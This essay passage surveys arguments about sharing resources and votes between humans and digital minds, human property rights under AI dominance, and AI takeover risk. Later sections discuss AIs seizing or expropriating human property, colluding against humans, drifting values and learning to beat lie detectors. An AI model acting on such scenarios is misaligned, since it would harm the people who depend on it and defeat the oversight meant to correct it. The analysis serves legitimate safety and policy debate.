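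The bargain is also odd because one of the parties doesn't exist yet. Humans who think digital minds matter would have to negotiate for them. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has argued that we have reason never to create beings whose claims would override ours, which would avoid the need for a bargain. One argument for this is that morality is about making people happy and doesn't require us to create happy people. Shulman and Bostrom answer that a strict version of this view, on which an act is good only if it makes some particular person better off, would leave us no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change. Mathers replies that someone can be neutral about creating happy people without accepting the strict version.

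### Why an equal basic income fails

Shulman describes how sharing natural-resource income through equal payments to everyone would fail, even though it seems fair. He doesn't do the calculation, but suppose, as an illustration, that a fund has 10^16 watts to distribute, that it pays every mind the same amount, and that every mind has one vote.

| Who shares the fund | Energy for each | Humans' share of votes |
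|---|---|---|
| 10 billion humans | 1,000,000 watts | 100% |
| The same humans and 1 trillion AIs | about 9,900 watts | 1% |
| After each AI makes 1,000 copies | about 10 watts | 0.001% |

A human body uses about 100 watts, so humans who depend on the fund would starve on the 10 watts each in the last row. AIs that need 20 watts couldn't live on that either, and would have to stop multiplying at about 500 trillion. But many AIs could be much smaller than a human mind. Shulman told Patel that the payment would fall to roughly the subsistence level of whichever qualifying mind needed the least to survive.

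Most AIs might not want to copy themselves, but this wouldn't help for long, because those that spent their income on copies would make up a growing share of the population. Shulman thinks the collapse could be almost instantaneous. An AI could divide its existing hardware among a thousand slow copies and collect a thousand payments if the fund paid each copy in full. If every copy needs a new computer, though, "almost instantaneous" seems too fast.

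Mathers questions whether fairness requires equal payments. Many countries pay disability benefits, and few people think this discriminates against everyone else. A government could likewise pay humans more because they cost more to keep alive. In the example, giving every human today's 2,000 watts would take only 0.2% of the fund. This is a good answer as long as the government provides for humans first. If it also promised 20 watts to every AI, a quadrillion AIs would need twice what the fund contains. And if it paid whoever would benefit most, it would buy a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human, as Shulman and Bostrom put it.

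Voting fails in the same way, and the resulting majority can rewrite the fund's rules. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also warns that one vote per AI instance would give most power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that a company could build AIs that always vote as it wishes and send it any money they receive, which would make their rights "empty shells" and leave the power with the company.

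Humans could refuse AIs the vote altogether. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes Emma, an imagined AI with a mind much like a human adult's. She has to live under laws and economic rules but can't vote, own property or enter contracts, and the company that made her doesn't let her express political views. If Emma matters as much as a human does, it is hard to see how this treatment could be just.

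### Rules for making new minds

Most of the proposed fixes would make those who create new minds provide for them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who wants to create a mind might first have to post a bond large enough to meet its needs, or obtain one of a limited number of permits. Shulman described another version to Patel, in which parents would have to give each new mind a minimum amount of their own resources. If the minimum were 10,000 watts, someone with a million watts could create 99 others and would then have only the minimum left. Nobody else would lose anything, as long as the new minds had no further claim on a common fund.

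Shulman also suggests letting societies choose for themselves. Some could have many members with few resources each, and others could have fewer, richer members. This works only if each society has to live on what it already owns, because a worldwide basic income would make slow-growing societies pay for fast-growing ones.

For elections, Shulman and Bostrom propose that a creator might have to share its own voting power with its copies. If a voter made 999 copies, each of the thousand would have a thousandth of a vote, so copying would add no voting power. But someone would have to decide what counts as a copy, since a company could train slightly different minds and claim a new vote for each. *Artificial Persons* (2026) raises the deeper problem that there may be no clear answer to how many persons make up a system that can copy itself and merge with others. Tying votes to the creator's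 original vote avoids the need to count persons, but then AIs get only the votes that humans choose to share with them.

Enforcing limits on the reproduction of digital minds would be intrusive. Someone could create minds secretly on a private computer, so Bostrom and Shulman think society would need to know what happens on any hardware capable of running them. They suggest that a digital inspector could examine a machine, report only whether it had found a crime, and then erase its memory of everything else. Shulman also admits that limiting reproduction to keep average incomes up could prevent the creation of someone who would have lived far better than anyone does today.

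### Is a lasting human privilege fair?

Shulman and Bostrom test these rules against two principles about beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience. Under the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, such beings have the same moral status even if one runs on silicon and the other on neurons. Under the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, they have the same moral status even if they came into existence in different ways.

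The paper applies the principles by considering what we would accept for humans with the same abilities as digital minds. If people could pour garden waste into a reactor and get a baby every few minutes, governments would surely limit how many babies each person made, because otherwise a few people would bankrupt the welfare system. A limit on copying digital minds is therefore consistent with the principles, since it would apply to anyone who could reproduce that fast.

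Dividing a vote among copies is harder to defend, because a copy with a thousandth of a vote might differ from a mind with a full vote only in its origin. Bostrom and Shulman reply that equal moral status doesn't always require equal treatment, and that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to remove the incentive to make them. But this penalises the copies for something their maker did. Many legal systems once stopped children born outside marriage from inheriting, partly to discourage such births, and few people would defend that now. It seems fairer to restrict the maker.

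The two principles are also narrower than their names suggest. Mathers points out that someone who believes only biological brains can be conscious could accept the substrate principle and still deny that digital minds have any interests. And both principles apply only to beings with the same experience, so they don't cover how to weigh our claims against those of a super-beneficiary that felt pleasures no human could feel.

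Shulman told 80,000 Hours that humans need "some degree of stable favouritism" to meet their basic needs. He and Bostrom consider whether humans may favour their own species, as states already favour their own citizens over poorer foreigners. They are wary of the idea because people have used similar arguments to justify racial oppression and cruelty to animals. Appealing to social ties wouldn't reliably favour humans, since many people may be closer to an AI assistant than to a stranger on another continent. And if humans justified a large share by their power, that justification would no longer apply once they lost it.

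They prefer a more modest defence, which presents human privilege as a practical compromise, whether or not it is the best outcome in moral theory. They note that societies protect minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. They at least address the problem openly. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (2025), criticise three recent books for adopting principles that could push human interests far down the list and then playing down that implication.

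The strength of the defence depends on how much humans ask for. The first 100 watts keep a person alive, and few people would call that an unfair privilege. The other 1,900 watts of a 2,000-watt life could run 95 digital minds at 20 watts each. If those minds already existed and would die without that power, ordinary human comfort would be hard to justify. But the same comfort would deprive no one if the minds had never been created and anyone who did create one had to provide for it. The case for a comfortable human share therefore depends heavily on having the reproduction rules in place before digital minds start being copied.

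## Could humans keep their property once AIs hold most of the power?

Rules about who may create new minds protect humans only while somebody enforces them, and in Shulman's future most soldiers, police and officials could be AIs. When Patel asked him in 2023 how biological humans could matter among far more powerful beings, Shulman answered that personal strength isn't very important. Most people today couldn't win a fight to the death, let alone defeat an army, but they keep their homes because the people who run the courts and the police want to enforce their rights. He thinks humans could rely in the same way on aligned AI, meaning AI that is motivated to do what the people it serves want. Such AIs might represent you in a legal system too complicated for any human to fully understand, protect you from frauds far cleverer than today's, or work out which vote would best serve your interests.

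Patel said this sounded like the way governments protect endangered species by prosecuting poachers and paying for reserves, and he wasn't sure he wanted humans to be in that position. Shulman replied that conservationists try to keep a species going, and mostly don't try to give individual animals what they want, such as regular meals or help finding a mate. He said an aligned assistant would be more like a legal guardian, who acts for someone unable to manage alone. Human guardians sometimes abuse that power for their own benefit, but Shulman argues that AI guardians won't want to if researchers solve alignment.

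Patel still thought humans would at best be like protected children. Shulman disagreed, arguing that humans can understand summaries and choose between options. A president has authority over science policy without understanding most of the sciences, and can use it well if the advisers are honest. Similarly, people could tell their AIs how crowded a society they wanted, or who should get unclaimed galaxies, and leave the details to the AIs. This is a good answer if the AIs are honest. But a president who doubts an adviser can dismiss them and ask a rival, whereas a second AI's opinion would be worth little if every available AI had the same hidden flaw.

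### A million years in one calendar year

Human property rights would also have to last for a very long time as AIs experience it. Shulman points out that if AIs think a million times faster than people, each calendar year gives them a million subjective years in which to change their laws or come into conflict with one another. Suppose AI society had a war or seized the humans' property once every thousand subjective years. That would happen about once a calendar year if AIs thought a thousand times faster than people, and about every nine hours if they thought a million times faster.

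Shulman doesn't calculate how reliable the arrangement would have to be. At the millionfold speed, 50 calendar years amount to 50 million subjective years. For people to have a 90% chance of keeping their property that long, the risk of losing it would have to stay below about one in 500 million per subjective year. No human constitution has lasted long enough to provide evidence of that level of reliability.

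This calculation is probably too pessimistic. Faster thinking doesn't make factories or armies a million times faster, so some causes of conflict would still develop over calendar years. Shulman also expects rapid technological progress to end fairly soon, as technology approaches physical limits, and societies should then change more slowly. People would also pay attention to a war that might come this year, even if they would ignore one that might come in a century. Shulman would give up a year or two of progress to manage the change better.

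Above all, Shulman thinks a lasting society has to rule out disasters that nobody can reverse. If one election in 50 produced a dictator whose AI police could keep him in power forever, democracy would not survive for long. Humans would not keep their property for long either if they faced a similar risk of having it taken and had no way to get it back.

Shulman suggests giving everyone now alive a pension or an endowment that later governments can't tax away. But anyone with enough power to change the law could cancel it, so he wants the first AIs to have motives that protect it. They would prefer humans to survive, even though supporting them is expensive, and would try to prevent political changes that might later get humans killed. In their 2020 paper, Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a "supermajority" of happy digital minds who would uphold a compromise such as policy C, which leaves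 0.01% for humans, and design their successors to do the same.

Passing on a motive may be harder than giving it to the first generation, because a new model, unlike a copied program, could lack the motive its predecessor had. If one in a thousand of the AIs with the motive lost it in each generation and nobody corrected the loss, only about 37% would still have it after a thousand generations. The AIs with the motive would have to notice this drift while they were still a supermajority. Shulman expects superhuman forecasting to help AIs design stable institutions, which is plausible but untested.

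### Is consent worth anything if someone designed it?

If AIs want humans to keep their share, nobody has to force them to accept it, but their makers would have given them that wish. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to parents instilling values in their children. Parents routinely teach respect for elders and existing institutions. Many people would object, though, if parents edited an embryo's genes to produce that respect, because this would bypass the child's own mind.

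Shulman and Bostrom think the case of AIs differs from that of the engineered child in two ways. Parents can leave an embryo's genes alone, but programmers have to train an AI somehow. Any training will give it some preferences, so they might as well choose ones with good results. The child might also have deeper desires that conflict with the added one, and grow up guilty or frustrated. Programmers might be able to avoid this in an AI, especially if respect for humans were only a light addition that left it free to pursue its other goals.

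The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has a harder case, which Shulman described to 80,000 Hours. Engineers put an AI in a probe that will fall into the Sun while sending back data, and they have made it love the mission and consider its own destruction well worth it. People might call a human astronaut who chose this heroic, but here the engineers made the choice. Schwitzgebel is torn, but he tends to think that anyone who creates a mind like ours should make it value its own survival and dignity.

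Steve Petersen, another philosopher, thinks it can be acceptable to create AIs that want to serve their makers' goals. The debate between the two men includes the example of a sheepdog, which loves herding and suffers if its owner never lets it herd. Letting the dog herd is clearly kind, so anyone who objects has to say that the breeders were wrong to produce such a dog.

Shulman suspects that Schwitzgebel's view is "too parochial", because humans care about status and survival for evolutionary reasons. But he doesn't think an AI's consent is always enough. Someone could design an AI that kept choosing painful experiences while other parts of its mind strongly opposed them, and its consent would not make this acceptable.

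Designed consent has some value, because an AI that wants humans to keep their endowment won't feel frustrated when they do. But it isn't evidence that the terms are fair, since the AI would have agreed to whatever its makers chose. The terms have to be defensible on other grounds, and leaving humans a ten-thousandth of everything is a much smaller sacrifice for AIs than falling into the Sun. It is harder to say whether the AIs should be able to change their minds, as children can when they reject what their parents taught them. AIs that can might one day cancel the human share, but otherwise they will have to live with their makers' mistakes forever.

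### Would indifferent AIs leave humans a share?

Carl Shulman argues that human institutions or aligned AIs could guarantee people a share of the wealth at very low cost. That low cost doesn't imply that AIs with no interest in humans would leave them enough to live on, though some people argue that it does.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, argues against the idea in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. If AIs surrounded the Sun with solar collectors and left a gap for the Earth, they would give up about the same fraction of its light as $77 is of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault can easily afford to send you $77, but he won't without a reason.

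Trade wouldn't necessarily give AIs a reason to let humans keep their property. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky points out that this result assumes both countries go on existing, and doesn't show that the weaker one can earn enough to live on. When cars replaced horses, a horse's work no longer always paid for its hay, and owners sent horses to glue factories. AIs might likewise get more from the Earth's sunlight by using it themselves than by leaving it to the people who need it and trading with them. Yudkowsky also doubts that all AIs would be content with a modest amount of energy, since companies make more money from systems that pursue their goals hard.

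Yudkowsky doesn't dispute the arithmetic. He notes that 8 billion human bodies run on about 800 billion watts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. AIs that wanted people to live could provide this power without using the rest of the solar system, but a larger solar system wouldn't help people if the AIs didn't want them to live.

The best reply is that AIs might care a little about humans. Some commenters under the essay pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, which makes him a poor example of someone who spares nothing. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued more carefully in a comment on Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth, so even a very weak preference for keeping them alive could outweigh the gain. He still thought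 a takeover had something like a 50% chance of killing billions of people. According to a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, Shulman has said that he agrees with Christiano's arguments "approximately in full".

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research estimated that keeping humans alive would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month. But he also thinks this expansion would drive humans extinct if the AIs had no motive to spare them. He therefore agrees with Yudkowsky about what indifferent AIs would do, and their dispute is about whether AIs that seized power would be completely indifferent.

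AIs that cared a little about people might still not make them rich, or even keep them alive. One commenter imagined an AI that would pay a dollar to keep you alive. If other AIs were taking the Earth apart, air and food would cost far more than a dollar, and you would die. An AI that cared slightly more might keep people as pets, or store them as software because that costs less than preserving a planet. This is Patel's endangered-species worry. To make people wealthy, AIs would have to care about what people want as well as whether people exist.

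In 2023, Shulman told Patel that the chance of a forcible AI takeover was "one in four or one in five", depending on the day. He might have said 10% in the 2000s, when he expected researchers to have decades longer to prepare. His estimate covers AIs overthrowing the world's governments. It excludes futures in which humans choose to treat AIs as people and become a small minority, an outcome he thinks could be good.

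Shulman's hopes depend partly on researchers catching bad motives in early, weaker systems and then using trustworthy AIs to help with the next ones. Patel wondered whether punishing an AI each time an imperfect lie detector caught it would only teach it to lie better. Shulman replied that people beat polygraphs by controlling bodily signs. Researchers, he said, could examine an AI's internal workings and train it to expose its own bad motives, though they had yet to build these lie detectors.

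### Giving AIs a reason to need the law

Guive Assadi thinks humans could be safer even among AIs that didn't care about them. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI companies. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan (*Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*), he proposed giving AIs with lasting goals of their own the right to earn wages, sign contracts and own property. These AIs would then have savings to protect, and robbing humans would weaken the system that protected those savings.

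Assadi compares this to Alaska, where all property is worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and divide that property among themselves, but he says they don't because every other property owner would wonder whether they were next. People would also work and invest less, as happened in Russia after 1917, when the Bolsheviks seized almost all the land and factories, and industrial output fell by 80%.

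Filan objected that Alaskans do useful work and are much like other Americans. If humans produced nothing, he argued, AIs could agree to rob only those who produced nothing, and every working AI would feel safe. Assadi answered that AIs would expect newer models to replace them eventually, leaving them with savings but no useful work, so they wouldn't want a rule that allowed robbing the unproductive. The best AIs might not fear being replaced, but they would need weaker AIs to work for them, who might strike or demand higher wages.

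This argument has an advantage over designing the AIs' motives, because it relies on the AIs' own interests and gives them rights in return. But Filan asked why a company would build an AI that could keep its own wages. Assadi's main answer was that the company could train the AI to hand over most of them. Filan replied that if companies can do that, they can presumably also train AIs to leave humans alone, and then property rights hardly matter. Assadi thinks the rights would matter later, because AIs' values are likely to drift over many generations, even if the first ones turn out well.

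Assadi and Filan also argued about history, since technologically advanced societies have often taken land from weaker ones. Assadi thinks conquerors rarely take everything, because taxing people is usually more profitable than killing them. He admits that Tasmania is an exception, since British settlers took the island and nearly wiped out its Aboriginal people, although some descendants survive. But he thinks AIs and humans would be different, because in Tasmania the technological gap was enormous from the start and the two groups had never shared a system of property. Filan suggested that AIs would eventually be just as far ahead of humans. Assadi agreed, but expects AIs and humans to have lived under the same laws for a long time by then.

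The history of the Cherokee suggests this might not be enough. By Assadi's own account, they had adopted modern farming and a government modelled on the American one, but Andrew Jackson's administration still broke its agreements and took their land. Assadi calls this irrational, because it taught other tribes never to trust the United States, but that didn't protect the Cherokee.

Filan also asked about partial expropriation. Before Jackson, Thomas Jefferson wanted to press Native Americans to give up perhaps 90% of their land in return for tools and training in modern farming. Assadi considers that plan economically rational, though unjust, and AIs might see a similar advantage in taking most of what humans own. With 1% of Shulman's Earth-only energy budget, each person would have 10,000 watts. Losing 90% would leave 1,000 watts, about half of what people use today. People who also owned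 resources in space could lose a much larger fraction and stay rich, as long as the AIs didn't later take the rest.

One theft could also lead to others. Filan imagined many AIs, each with a 0.5% chance of starting to expropriate humans. With a hundred AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would start is 39%. The others would then have less reason to hold back. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning" but hoped that AIs would police each other.

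Shulman puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10% if governments follow his advice, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Much of the remaining risk comes from a single AI, or a tightly coordinated group, overtaking the rest of the world economy so fast that it doesn't need anyone else. Property rights would give such an AI no reason to spare humans. The fast growth he expects makes such a sudden lead easier to imagine.

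### Would today's ownership survive?

Ben Thompson, who analyses the technology industry, doubts that present property rights would last. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* (2026), he says it seems odd that AIs could become capable of everything and still obey humans and the property laws of 2025. He finds it more realistic that humans would lose control. If humans kept control and everyone had plenty, he expects that ideas about property would change considerably.

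The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital* (2026), expects AIs to end up with nearly all capital if the law lets them own any, and to find it very hard to do business if it doesn't. He also thinks AIs could work together to take humans' property while still respecting each other's, as has often happened to groups with a lot of wealth but little power. This is a serious problem for Assadi, whose argument depends on AIs seeing an attack on human property as a threat to their own.

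Mowshowitz accepts that a very small tax could support everyone in great comfort if humans stayed in control and could enforce it. Shulman's proposal could work even if today's ownership didn't survive, because a protected endowment would be a new right. The history Mowshowitz mentions even suggests that a small share could be safer than a large one, since AIs would gain less by taking it. If so, the most dangerous time would be early on, when AIs already had most of the power but humans still owned almost everything.
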